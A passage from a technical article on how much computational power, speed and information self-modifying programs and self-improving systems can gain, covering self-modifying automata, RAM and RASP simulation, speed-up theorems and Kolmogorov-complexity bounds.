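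2. It reads the first a and creates N₁, with a transition from N₁ to N₀ that reads b.
3. It reads the second a and creates N₂, with a transition from N₂ to N₁ that reads b.
4. It moves from Read to Turn and adds an empty move from Turn to N₂.
5. It moves to N₂, reads b to reach N₁, reads b again to reach N₀, and moves to End.

The string is finished and the automaton is in its accepting state, so it accepts. With aab it would stop at N₁, which isn't an accepting state, and with aabbb it would reach End with a letter left over and no transition to read it. If it moved to Turn after the first a, it would reach N₁, where it can read only a b, so that choice also fails. After n a's, the only way from Turn to End is a chain with exactly n b's. The automaton then has n + 5 states and n + 5 transitions, or seven of each for aabb and 1,005 of each for a thousand a's.

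No fixed finite automaton accepts exactly this language. Suppose one did, with k states and never more than one transition to choose from. There are more strings of 0 to k a's than there are states, so two of these strings, with different lengths i and j, must leave the automaton in the same state. From then on it treats them alike. Since it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it must also accept j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language. Allowing a choice of transitions doesn't help, because a standard construction turns any such automaton with k states into one that has at most 2ᵏ states and no choices, and the same argument applies to that one.

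### How limits on growth affect the result

The a-and-b automaton adds each new state in front of the last one, so it later passes through the newest state first, as in a stack. If each letter instead adds a transition from the old state to the new one, the automaton passes through the states in the order in which it created them, as in a queue. Rubinstein and Shutt use this to accept the language of strings such as abbabb, in which a sequence of a's and b's is followed by an exact copy. A finite automaton with a stack can accept the a-and-b language but not this one.

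An automaton with no register gains no computational power from adding transitions, because it can connect only its original states, and there are finitely many ways to connect them. With four states and two letters, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible transitions, counting empty moves. A fixed automaton with a finite number of states, at most 4 × 2⁴⁸ (about a thousand trillion), can record the present state and which of the 48 transitions the self-modifying automaton has added so far.

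Two further reports called *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, by Rubinstein and Shutt (1995) and by Shutt (1995) alone, work out what automata can recognise under other limits:

| Limit on growth | What the automaton can recognise |
|---|---|
| First order, no registers | Regular languages only |
| First order, one register | All ultralinear languages and some that no automaton with a stack accepts, but not n a's, n b's and n c's |
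| No empty moves | Context-sensitive languages at most |
| A finite list of computable actions | Every language that a Turing machine accepts |

Ultralinear languages are those that an automaton with a stack can accept while switching between adding to the stack and removing from it at most a fixed number of times. The a-and-b language needs a single switch. Shutt proves that one register is not enough for strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. Any sufficiently long string that a first-order automaton with one register accepts contains one or two pieces that can be repeated together any number of times, and the automaton must also accept the resulting strings. Each piece must contain only one kind of letter, because repeating a piece with mixed letters would put them in the wrong order. Repeating the pieces then increases the number of at most two of the three letters, so the counts no longer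 match. With two registers, the automaton can build one chain for the b's and another for the c's while it reads the a's.

Without empty moves, the automaton must read a letter every time it changes itself, so it can change itself at most once per letter of the string. A Turing machine can store the list of changes in the squares that the letters occupied and look up the available transitions from it, so it needs only one more square than the string has letters. Context-sensitive languages are those that a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept with an amount of tape proportional to the length of the input. This limit on how fast the automaton grows therefore means that it can recognise only context-sensitive languages.

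### From new states to a Turing machine

A self-modifying finite automaton can match a Turing machine if its transitions can add transitions that add further transitions, and so on to any order. Shutt shows that for any Turing machine with n internal states, some self-modifying finite automaton with 2n + 1 registers accepts the same language.

The automaton represents the Turing machine's tape as a chain of transitions, one per square. The action attached to each transition encodes the symbol in that square and, if the Turing machine is scanning the square, the machine's current state. The automaton builds the first chain as it reads its input. To simulate a step, it moves along the chain without reading anything, and each action adds one transition to a second chain, which represents the tape one step later. Most actions copy the symbol. The action at the scanned square adds a transition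 with the new symbol and marks the square to its left or right as the next one to scan. The automaton also adds a blank square at each end so that the tape never runs out. It then moves along the second chain to build a third.

The system needs 2n + 1 registers because one joins the ordinary links and each of the n conditions needs two, one for arriving in a square from the left and one for arriving from the right.

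This automaton often has a choice of transitions, but its power does not depend on that choice. Shutt also constructs a version that never has more than one transition available during a run. This version needs 2n + 6 registers and a special symbol that marks the end of the input.

Conversely, Rubinstein and Shutt prove that a self-modifying finite automaton accepts only languages that a Turing machine can accept, provided that the automaton has a finite list of actions and that an algorithm can compute the effect of each. The simulation argument gives the same limit.

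Shutt also examines a much stricter condition, strong state-determinism. It requires that no more than one transition ever apply, even if the automaton is moved to any of its states at any point in a run and continues from there on any input. Automata that satisfy this condition and never delete transitions accept only regular languages. Suppose such an automaton reaches a state that it created during the run. If it is then returned to the start with the same input, but keeps the transitions it has added, it can repeat its earlier moves and build a second route that reads the same letters from the start but ends in a different new state. More than one transition applies at the point where the two routes diverge, which violates the condition. The automaton can therefore visit only its original states, so a fixed automaton can accept the same language. Shutt conjectures that automata satisfying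 the condition could match a Turing machine if their transitions could delete themselves after use.

Later researchers have returned to the model. Shutt's web page, also titled *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, lists a 1999 journal article by Wang, Inoue, Ito and Okazaki, *A note on self-modifying finite automata*. *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (2023) cites this article and the earlier reports, and suggests extracting such automata from trained neural networks that modify their own weights.

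### Asking whether the changeable part can grow

To judge whether self-modification could take a proposed system into a higher class, one should check whether its changeable part can grow without limit and whether the system can later use what it has added. In these models, those two conditions determine the answer. An automaton gains no computational power if it only adds states to a log and never passes through them, or if it constantly rewrites itself but stays within a fixed size.

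Keung and Tyagi describe a sensor controller of the second kind. Its battery has six levels, and each time the battery drops a level, the controller deletes the two states that process data at the old level and adds two for the new one. An ordinary automaton that contains the states for all six levels behaves identically. Machine C also has a fixed size and is in the same class as A and B, even though it can reach more functions than A. So when two systems are both finite, the test doesn't replace counting the functions each can reach.

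For a physical system, such as an AI agent that adds to its own code and files, the functions it can compute depend on the machine model one chooses. If the agent has unlimited memory in that model, any fixed program it is compared with must have unlimited memory too.

### How false claims of extra power arise

These results compare a self-modifying automaton that can store unlimited information in its new states with an ordinary automaton that has no additional storage, so it is misleading to conclude from them that self-modification turns a finite automaton into a Turing machine. An ordinary automaton with a counter that can hold any whole number also recognises the a-and-b language, using rules that never change. It adds 1 for every a, subtracts 1 for every b, and accepts if the counter ends at zero, has never gone below zero, and no a comes after a b. An ordinary flowchart with a counter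 can likewise match Reiter's growing program by counting how many times q is true and then doing A once more than that.

Limiting the memory of both automata also makes the comparison fair. If the self-modifying automaton has room for at most a thousand a's, a fixed automaton with 2,001 states accepts exactly the same strings, using 1,001 states to count the a's and 1,000 to count the b's still to come. Under such limits, both can recognise only regular languages. Both can do whatever a Turing machine can if they have unlimited memory in a suitable form, such as a tape for the fixed automaton and new states for the self-modifying one.

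The rule for making changes can also be a hidden source of extra power. Rubinstein and Shutt define a more general self-modifying automaton that may have infinitely many actions, whose effects need not be computable. They prove that such automata can accept any language, including the set of all programs that halt. The automaton does this by using a different action for every string it might have read so far. Each action adds a transition to the accepting state for exactly those next letters that would complete a string in the language. The automaton's definition therefore contains all the right answers, and a fixed machine given the same list could look them up.

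The claims in Wiedermann (2024), *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, require the same care. He argues that any fixed language model is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that also produces output, and that a lineage of evolving models is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with advice. He says the second equivalence suggests that lineages have "super-Turing" power. Advice is extra information that the machine receives as its input gets longer. It doesn't depend on what the input contains, and there may be no algorithm that could produce it.

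Wiedermann compares a single model of fixed size with an unlimited lineage of models. Even an ordinary program with unlimited memory can do more than a finite-state transducer, so much of the gap comes from memory, and the rest comes from the advice. If a program generated each model in the lineage from the one before, a universal machine could generate and run the same models, so the lineage could compute nothing that an ordinary Turing machine could not. If the models also learned from outside data, the universal machine would need the same data.

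## Bounding the time and memory that self-modification can save

A universal machine can simulate any self-modifying program, but the simulation takes extra steps. This overhead limits how much time self-modification can save. If a fixed program can simulate every self-modifying program by taking ten steps for each original step, then no self-modifying program is more than ten times as fast as the best fixed program for the same task.

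The Turing machine is a poor model for measuring this overhead because it spends so much time moving along its tape. Two other models are closer to real computers and differ from each other mainly in where they store the program.

### A fixed program and a stored program

*Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) defines both models. The random-access machine, or RAM, has a fixed program and an endless row of numbered registers, each holding a whole number of any size. It can load constants, add, subtract, read input, print output, and jump to another line of the program if a register holds a positive number. It also has indirect addressing, so an instruction can look up a register's number in another register. Without this, a fixed program could use only the registers whose numbers appear in its text.

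The random-access stored-program machine, or RASP, keeps its program in the same registers as its data. Each instruction takes up two registers, one for the operation's code and one for a number or address. For example, the code 2 followed by 50 adds the contents of register 50 to the accumulator, a separate register for arithmetic. Cook and Reckhow's RASP has no indirect addressing, so a program that needs this instruction to use a different register must overwrite the 50. A program that stores a list of unknown length therefore has to modify itself.

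### How each machine imitates the other

A RASP can imitate a RAM by replacing each RAM instruction with at most six of its own. If the RAM's program has 100 instructions, the RASP's version fills at most 1,200 registers, and the data move up by 1,200 to make room. Suppose the RAM copies register 8 into whichever register is named in register 5, and register 5 contains 7. The RASP does the following:

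1. It loads 1,200 into the accumulator.
2. It adds the contents of register 1,205, which gives 1,207.
3. It writes 1,207 into the address part of instruction 6.
4. It loads 0 into the accumulator.
5. It adds the contents of register 1,208, the number to copy.
6. It stores the accumulator in register 1,207.

In the other direction, the RAM simulates the RASP by running an interpreter, as a universal machine does. It keeps a copy of the RASP's memory in its own registers. In each round it reads an operation code and an address from the copy and carries out the operation on the copy, even if this overwrites an instruction.

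Both imitations multiply the running time by at most a constant. Cook and Reckhow conclude that if one machine can recognise a set of strings in time proportional to T(n), where n is the length of the string and T(n) is at least n, then so can the other. Self-modification therefore saves at most a constant factor in time. It also saves at most a fixed number of registers, because the interpreter uses one register for each register of the RASP plus a fixed number for itself.

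Changing to a different kind of machine can increase the running time far more. Cook and Reckhow's bound for imitating T steps of a RAM on a Turing machine with several tapes is T³ steps if every RAM instruction counts as one step, and T² if an instruction counts as more steps the more digits it handles. The imitation is slow because the Turing machine has to keep the RAM's registers as a list on its tape and run along the list for every instruction.

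### Functions that need a self-modifying program for the best time

Self-modifying programs can still be faster than fixed ones within a constant factor. Cook and Reckhow note that their RASP, with indirect addressing and a cost of one step per instruction, is essentially a machine that Juris Hartmanis had described. On that machine, there are arbitrarily complex functions with an optimal program, whose running time no other program can improve by a constant factor. None of these optimal programs is a fixed procedure, meaning a program that doesn't modify itself. The proof uses the size of the functions' values.

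For example, suppose the task is to compute 2ᵀ for a given number T, and one instruction can add a register to itself. An addition can at most double the largest number in memory, so any program needs almost T additions. A fixed program might have a loop of 100 doublings followed by two instructions that count and jump back. It then takes 102 steps for every 100 doublings, 2 per cent more than the minimum. A longer loop would reduce this excess, but a fixed program with m instructions must use at least one step in every m for a jump instead of a doubling. The excess is therefore at least about 1/m, however large T is.

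A self-modifying program can set the length of its loop after reading T. Suppose it writes a loop of √T doublings, and that working out the length and writing the code take ten steps per doubling. For T = 1,000,000, it writes 1,000 doublings in 10,000 steps, then runs the loop 1,000 times, which adds 2,000 steps for counting and jumping. The total is 1,012,000 steps, 1.2 per cent above the minimum. For T = 1,000,000,000,000, the excess falls to 0.0012 per cent, but the loop takes up a million instructions of memory.

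So for large enough T the self-modifying program beats any given fixed program, but only by a small margin if the fixed program has a long loop. The margin also depends on treating each addition as one step. Suppose instead that the number of steps grows with the number of digits, as Cook and Reckhow propose. A million doublings then take about a trillion steps, while counting and jumping after every doubling takes only about 40 million, so self-modification can save almost nothing. A one-step multiplication instruction would make a much greater difference than self-modification, because starting from 2 and squaring twenty times gives a number that takes more than a million doublings to reach.

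*k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs* (Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig, 1992) proves a similar gap for a more ordinary task, copying a block of N words to k other places in memory. The program receives the block addresses only when it starts. Its processor has index registers. The hardware adds a register's contents to an address, so a program can step through a block by increasing one number. Copying each word takes one load and k stores, or k + 1 steps.

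A self-modifying program can write the k + 1 block addresses into its own instructions and step through all the blocks with a single index register. A fixed program with only k index registers can't follow k + 1 blocks at once, so it needs extra steps. Mehlhorn and colleagues show that it needs at least N/(8r²) of them for large blocks, where r is the total number of registers in the processor.

A fixed program with one index register and four registers in all therefore needs at least 2 + 1/128 steps per word to copy to one block. A self-modifying program that writes 768 copies of its inner code needs 2 + 1/256 steps per word, plus a fixed number of steps to write those copies. The proven saving is less than 0.2 per cent, and a fixed program with a second index register would be at least as fast. The proof assumes that loads and stores have only limited effects on the processor, and Mehlhorn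 and colleagues leave the general case open.

Whether such small differences matter depends on the machine model. They matter little on a Turing machine, because of the linear speed-up theorem in Hartmanis and Stearns's *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. Packing several squares of tape into one, using a larger alphabet, makes the machine faster by a constant factor but requires a bigger instruction table. On random-access machines, a large enough constant factor does matter. Blass gives a theorem that there is a constant c such that, for every whole number d, some problem can be solved in c × d × n steps but not in d × n.

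### The emulation penalty

Simulation overhead can also serve as a measure of a system's power to change itself. A person with a long paper tape can work through any program by hand, but this is far slower than becoming a machine that runs it. An informal proposal called the emulation penalty puts a number on the difference. For each program P that the system's hardware could run, one takes the ratio

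time of the system's fastest emulation of P ÷ time of P when it runs directly on the hardware

The system's emulation penalty is the largest such ratio over all programs. The proposal's rough values are 1 for a system that can write and run machine code, 10 to 100 for one that can write only in a high-level language, and billions or more for one that must use a paper tape. A system with a low penalty can run any program at close to full speed. Machine A has no finite penalty, because no setting of its weights makes it behave like B's table.

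The definition needs several repairs before one can calculate with it:

- The largest ratio may not exist. If an emulation takes T² steps for a program that runs for T steps, the ratio is T, which grows without limit. The penalty should therefore be a function of running time and not a single number.
- Starting an emulator takes time, which dominates the ratio for very short programs. A start-up cost and a cost per step are more informative when stated separately.
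- "Emulation" could mean following P step by step or merely giving the same answers. In the second case, the system could use a better algorithm than P, and there may be no fastest one. A usable definition has to say which steps the emulation must reproduce.
- An emulator takes up memory, so it can't run a program that needs all the memory there is. The definition must either exclude such programs or let the system overwrite the emulator.

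Even after these repairs, the penalty measures only how fast the system could run a program once it had one. A system that can write machine code has a penalty of 1 even if it never writes anything useful.

### A program that removes its own interpreter

A system with a high penalty can sometimes reduce the time or memory it needs for one task. For example, one variant of machine C stores its weighted-sum readout as text, runs it through a software interpreter, and can also write machine code. The readout has six instructions: one fetches w₀, four add the weights of the inputs that are on, and one compares the sum with zero and gives the answer.

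Suppose the interpreter takes ten steps per instruction. It spends two reading the instruction, one moving to the next place in the text, five identifying the operation, one carrying it out, and one returning to the start of its own loop. A query of six instructions then takes 60 steps, only six of which carry out the operations. If C translates the readout into machine code, the interpreter is no longer needed and the query takes six steps.

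If the translation takes 40 steps for each of the six instructions and another 30 to direct future queries to the new code, it takes 270 steps in all. Each query then saves 54 steps, so C makes up the time spent on translation after 270 ÷ 54 = 5 queries.

| Queries | Steps with the interpreter | Steps with translation, including rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 276 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 360 | 306 |
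| 100 | 6,000 | 870 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 6,270 |

The gain can approach a factor of ten but never reach it, because the translated program still carries out the same six instructions. To gain more, C has to exploit something else that stays the same. For example, while its weights don't change, it could compute all 16 answers in advance and look them up. If each answer takes ten steps to compute and store, building the table takes 160 steps. A lookup that takes two steps saves four on each query, so C needs 40 queries to make up for building the table. But if C makes a mistake after 30 queries and trains on it, the weights change and the table may be wrong. By then the lookups have saved only 120 steps, so C has used 40 more steps than it would have without the table.

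Specialisation can save memory too. Lisper (1988) quotes an example from Radford Neal in a post to an online discussion group, *Self-modifying code (and space/time complexity)*. A loop runs L times, and each time it tests N conditions and calls one procedure for every condition that is true. The conditions never change during the loop, so the tests are redundant after the first pass. Neal's alternative tests each condition once and generates a new loop that contains only the calls it needs.

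With 1,000 rounds and 20 conditions, the original loop makes 20,000 tests and the generated version makes 20. A fixed program could also avoid the repeated tests by holding a separate loop for every combination of conditions, but it would need 2²⁰ loops, more than a million, while the generated loop needs at most 20 calls.

A fixed program can get most of this benefit by storing the new loop as a list of procedures to call and working through the list in every round. Another message in the thread *Self-modifying code (and space/time complexity)* describes a similar program that generates code in a very specialised language and then interprets it. Its running time grows at the same rate as that of specialised code, but with a larger constant factor. This fits Cook and Reckhow's result, since the large savings in time and memory come from working out once what the loop must do, and rewriting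 instructions saves only a further constant factor.

### Functions with no fastest program

Larger savings require a different algorithm, and for some functions there is always a better one. Blum's speed-up theorem, for which Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give a proof, starts with any computable function r, however fast it grows. There is then a computable function f such that every program for f has a rival program for f with

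time of the first program ≥ r(time of the rival)

on all sufficiently large inputs. If r(m) is 2ᵐ, then wherever the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on such an input, the rival takes at most 1,000. The rival has a faster rival of its own, and so on without end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft first prove this for the amount of tape a Turing machine uses. They number all Turing machines and choose a function h that grows so fast that h(n) is always greater than r(h(n − 1)). To define f(n), they look for the lowest-numbered machine i below n that they have not yet crossed off and that uses fewer than h(n − i) squares on input n. They make f(n) differ from that machine's answer and cross the machine off. If there is no such machine, f(n) is 0.

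A machine that computes f never gets crossed off, because it never gives a wrong answer. Machine i can therefore compute f only if it uses at least h(n − i) squares on all but finitely many inputs. Another program can use fewer by storing in advance which of the first i + 1 machines get crossed off, and when. It then simulates only machines with higher numbers, which takes at most h(n − i − 1) squares. By the choice of h, machine i uses more than r(h(n − i − 1)) squares. The result also holds for time, because time and tape use each bound the other through some computable function.

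Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the theorem with two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. For some functions, every program on the fast computer is slower than some other program for the same function on the slow computer, once the inputs are large enough.

The theorem does not guarantee that a self-modifying system can make any useful improvement. It concerns functions constructed to allow this speed-up, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that other functions have programs that no other program can beat by more than a certain factor. The speed-up may also begin only at inputs far larger than anyone will ever use, whereas people usually want answers for particular inputs or a limited range.

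The theorem guarantees that much faster programs exist, but no algorithm can reliably find them. Building a rival requires a table of which machines get crossed off, but a machine that has survived so far may still be crossed off later, so one can't tell when the table is complete. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that other constructions can't avoid the difficulty. Suppose an algorithm could list programs for f that included, for every program for f, a rival that used much less tape. A single program could then run the listed ones in turn, giving them a little more tape each time, until one of them finished. This program would use roughly as little tape as any program on the list, so the list could not contain a rival that used much less.

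### Counting the time spent finding the change

The most common error in claims about self-improvement is to compare running times before and after a change while leaving out the time spent finding it. If the search takes F steps, the rewriting takes R steps, and each later run saves s steps, the change pays for itself only after

(F + R) ÷ s

runs. The search includes every candidate that the system tried and rejected. Suppose C didn't know how to translate its readout and tested 200 possible rewrites at 5,000 steps each before it found one that worked. F is then 1,000,000, and the break-even point moves from 5 queries to more than 18,500. After 10,000 queries C would have a readout ten times as fast as before, but it would have taken 1,060,270 steps in total, compared with 600,000 if it had left its program alone. The Gödel machine, a proposed system that rewrites itself only after proving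 that the rewrite is worthwhile, has to pay for its search for proofs in the same way.

If C's designer supplied the translation method, C doesn't have to search for it. But a designer who knows the method could also build a fixed machine with the readout in machine code from the start. That machine would answer 1,000 queries in 6,000 steps, while C would need 6,270.

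## Bounding the information the system can gain

A system that modifies its own program without outside data can draw only on its initial contents and the results of its own computation. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and it puts a limit on how much information such a system can add to itself. The limit is so low that some writers use it as an argument against self-improving AI. For systems that learn from examples, a related bound limits the gap between training error and error on new examples.

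### The shortest description of a state

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits has a program that saves more than ten bits.

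No program can calculate the complexity K(x) of every string x. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Writing a short program for a string shows that its complexity is low, but high complexity is much harder to prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove a lower bound on any particular string's complexity. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

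### A closed system gains about log t bits

Suppose a system is deterministic and receives no input. Anyone who knows its update rule U, its starting state s₀ and the number of steps t can work out its state after t steps by applying the rule t times. A program that does this needs descriptions of those three things and a few fixed instructions, so

K(sₜ) ≤ K(U) + K(s₀) + K(t) + c

where c is the length of the fixed instructions. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, derive a bound of this form. Only K(t) changes as the system runs, and writing t in binary takes about log₂ t digits. The system can therefore gain roughly 20 bits in a million steps and 40 bits in a trillion. If the number also has to mark where it ends, a standard code raises these figures to 31 and 53.

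A machine that had carried out a billion billion steps per second since the beginning of the universe would have gained about 118 bits. The figure is the same whether the system adjusts weights or rewrites its whole program, because in the second case U is the interpreter, which does not change.

The bound is close to exact for a system that never repeats a state. One can recover t from the state by running the system from the start until that state appears, so the state must contain about as much information as t. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that the complexities of the state and of t differ by at most a constant. But the gain doesn't rise steadily, because some large numbers have short descriptions. A counter that reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ holds, in binary, a 1 followed by a thousand zeros, which is much simpler than most of the numbers it has passed.

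### Mahoney's model and Yampolskiy's survey

Matt Mahoney applied this argument to programs that write their own successors. In the mailing-list message *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents work out how to improve without outside information about how to do it. This restriction makes the system closed in the sense above.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* describes Mahoney's model of recursive self-improvement. A goal is a function that gives each output a numerical score. A program has the goal if, as it gets more time, its score never falls and always rises again later. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., each improving on the one before. P₁ is recursively self-improving if every program in the series prints the next one when given the special input −1.

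A description of Pₙ needs only P₁, the number n, and an instruction to follow the series that far. The complexity of Pₙ therefore grows no faster than log n. After a million rewrites, the program contains at most about 20 bits more information than the original, however long each rewrite took. Yampolskiy infers that the gain in knowledge would be very limited in practice.

A very simple program can satisfy the definition without learning anything. Suppose the score is the size of the number a program prints. Program Pₙ prints n × t when it has t steps available, and given the input −1, it outputs a copy of itself with n increased by one. Each program scores higher than the last once it has time to do the multiplication.

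Peter de Blanc, quoted in McCabe (2008), *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, used a similar machine to refute a stronger claim, that no machine can produce a more complex one. His machine copies itself and raises a model number by one each time. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are at least as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex. By the bound above, a descendant's complexity exceeds the first machine's by at most about the logarithm of its model number.

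Yampolskiy's survey collects many other limits on self-improvement, most of which don't yield a number:

- Physics limits how much any hardware can compute. Some problems, such as checkers, already have complete solutions that leave nothing to improve, and others have no solution at all.
- By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as intelligence. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid this problem.
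- A change may improve a system at chess and make it worse at poker, so it can be unclear whether the change is an improvement.
- A system that needs all its memory to model itself has none left in which to record the result.
- Small errors may build up over many generations until the system fails.

A system that rewrites itself can change its present behaviour, but this doesn't enlarge its reachable set. Machine B, for example, can't compute a given function until its table contains the right entries, even though the function is in its reachable set from the start. The survey also offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, but the proof doesn't distinguish present behaviour from the reachable set. The argument is that if a program can't solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then can, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along,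 which is a contradiction.

### What randomness and input add

The log t bound assumes that the system is deterministic, that it receives no input, and that description length is the right measure. Dropping either of the first two assumptions greatly raises the limit. If a system flips a coin 1,000 times and stores the results, its state will almost certainly gain more than 980 bits. Storing them makes the system no more capable, so a large gain in complexity can be useless. A pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short seed into a long string by a fixed procedure, adds no more than the length of its seed.

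For a system with input, one adds a description of everything it received:

K(sₜ) ≤ K(U) + K(s₀) + K(e₁, …, eₜ) + K(t) + c

Each example for machines A and B contains five bits, so 1,000 examples can supply up to 5,000 bits, but memory limits A to 40 bits and B to 16. The input matters more when there are few examples. Four examples contain 20 bits, but B can reach only 2,517 functions with them, which amounts to 11.3 bits.

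How much information a system can gain from its input depends on the input's complexity, not its length. A system that reads a trillion digits of π gains little more than a closed system, because a short program can print those digits, but a gigabyte of varied text and measurements could supply billions of bits. The log t bound therefore has little bearing on an AI agent that can search the internet or run experiments.

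### How much a learner's result depends on its examples

A learner can take in a lot of information from its examples and still do badly on new ones, because it may have stored peculiarities of the sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound this effect using mutual information, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. Let I be the mutual information between the training examples and the behaviour the learner ends up with. If n examples come independently from the same source, and the loss on each always lies between 0 and 1, then

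|average true error − average training error| ≤ √(I ÷ 2n)

The true error is the expected loss on a new example, and the training error is the average loss on the training examples. Both errors are averaged over all the training sets the source might have produced, so the gap between them in a single run can be larger. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as about 0.69.

If a learner can end up with only k different behaviours, I can't exceed ln k. For A and B, counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, this gives the following limits with 1,000 examples:

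| What one counts | k | ln k | Largest average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's behaviours | 1,882 | 7.54 | 0.061 |
| A's weight settings | 2⁴⁰ | 27.73 | 0.118 |
| B's behaviours | 65,536 | 11.09 | 0.074 |

On average, then, A's true error is at most 6.1 percentage points above its training error, and B's is at most 7.4 points above. Counting A's weight settings instead of its behaviours nearly doubles A's limit, even though the machine is the same. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that stored parameters may contain information about the training data that does not affect the predictions, which is a reason to count behaviours.

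Machine C has the same limit as A after 1,000 examples, because even if it makes its thousandth mistake on the last one, it only copies its current answers into the table. If the labels follow a threshold function, C makes at most 765 mistakes, so it keeps A's limit however many examples it sees. Xu and Raginsky stress this dependence on the data, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class.

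These limits can be very loose. Suppose all 16 input patterns are equally likely and each always has the same label. After 1,000 examples, the chance that B has not seen every pattern is about 10⁻²⁷. Its table is then almost certain to be correct whichever examples arrived, so I and the gap are both practically zero. B may have stored 16 bits about the function, but almost nothing about the particular sample. A small I doesn't show that learning succeeded, because a machine that always answers 0 has an I of exactly zero.

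The bound also covers a system that revises itself repeatedly using the same data. Xu and Raginsky show how to add up the information each stage takes from the examples, given the results of earlier stages. Suppose an agent considers 100 edits to its own code and accepts or rejects each after a test on the same 1,000 examples. If the examples affect the agent in no other way, its final program depends on them only through 100 yes-or-no decisions, so I is at most 100 × 0.693 = 69.3, and the gap is at most 0.186. With 1,000 edits, the limit rises to 0.589. Using fresh examples for each test would avoid this accumulation. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) derives a stricter bound from the information the result contains about each individual example.

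### A short description that takes a long time to unfold

The main objection to the log t bound is that its measure, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores how much computation a program needs. A short program may need an enormous amount to produce its results, so a system can become far more capable while its complexity hardly changes.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, is an example. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and ended with megabytes of weights and superhuman play. If we treat its random choices as the output of a pseudorandom generator, the whole process is a closed deterministic system. The games it played against itself don't count as input, because the system generated them. Even if training had taken a trillion trillion steps, the bound would allow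 the system's description length to grow by only about 80 bits, or ten bytes.

The rules of chess determine perfect play. A program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game needs little more than the rules and a few lines of code, but no computer could finish the search. A perfect player can therefore have lower Kolmogorov complexity than a mediocre one that stores a large table of openings. Training made AlphaZero able to find good moves in a reasonable time, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure that gain.

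*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* responds to a Twitter user who argued from Kolmogorov complexity that no intelligent program can improve itself recursively. Commenters on the post identified the mistake as assuming that a better model of the world always needs a longer program. One mentioned Levin search, a short program that runs all possible programs in turn and gives the shorter ones more time.

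Another comment defends one claim in the original argument, that a predictor that can eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex. For any program that always gives a prediction, one can construct a sequence whose every item is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every item wrong, yet the sequence is only slightly more complex than the program. A closed system can't acquire the complexity it would need to predict all such sequences, however long it runs. Chess and most practical tasks don't require the ability to predict all of them.

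### Adding running time to the measure

Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds a charge for time. It is the smallest value of

length of the program in bits + log₂ (number of steps it takes)

over all programs that print the string. The charge is small, because doubling the running time costs only one bit. A 1,000-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps scores 1,060, while a program that simply contains a 5,000-bit answer scores more than 5,000. For a closed system, the limit on the gain only doubles, to about 2 log₂ t, since one pays once to describe t and once for the running time. AlphaZero's 80 bits would become about 160. Levin's measure therefore doesn't answer the objection.

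A fixed time limit makes much more difference. The complexity of a state is then the length of the shortest program that prints it within T steps. If T is too small to repeat the training, and there is no quicker way to derive the weights, the program has to store them. The complexity of a player like AlphaZero could then be millions of bits. The result depends on T, and we usually can't prove that no quicker way exists. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study profiles that relate complexity to running time, aiming to predict which tasks or data will allow a self-improving system to make further progress.

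Charles Bennett proposed measuring computation time directly, as logical depth. The logical depth of a string is the smallest number of steps in which a program can print it, counting only programs whose length is within a chosen margin of the shortest. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program more or less contains the string and only has to copy it out. The weights of a self-taught player are deep if every program within that margin has to repeat something like the original training.

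Depth measures the work that the log t bound ignores, but not whether that work was useful. The result of a long, pointless calculation can be as deep as a chess player. Depth also can't be computed in general, because that would require knowing the length of the shortest program. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a related limit for several measures that rate random strings as simple, including a variant of depth. A closed system may pass through states that are highly complex by these measures, but finding those states involves questions that no algorithm can decide.

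### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues designed a newer measure, epiplexity, for observers with limited computing time. It splits the information in a set of data into structure that the observer can learn and noise that it can't predict. Suppose the observer has at most T steps. Among all probability models that run within this limit, one chooses the model P that minimises

length of P in bits + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

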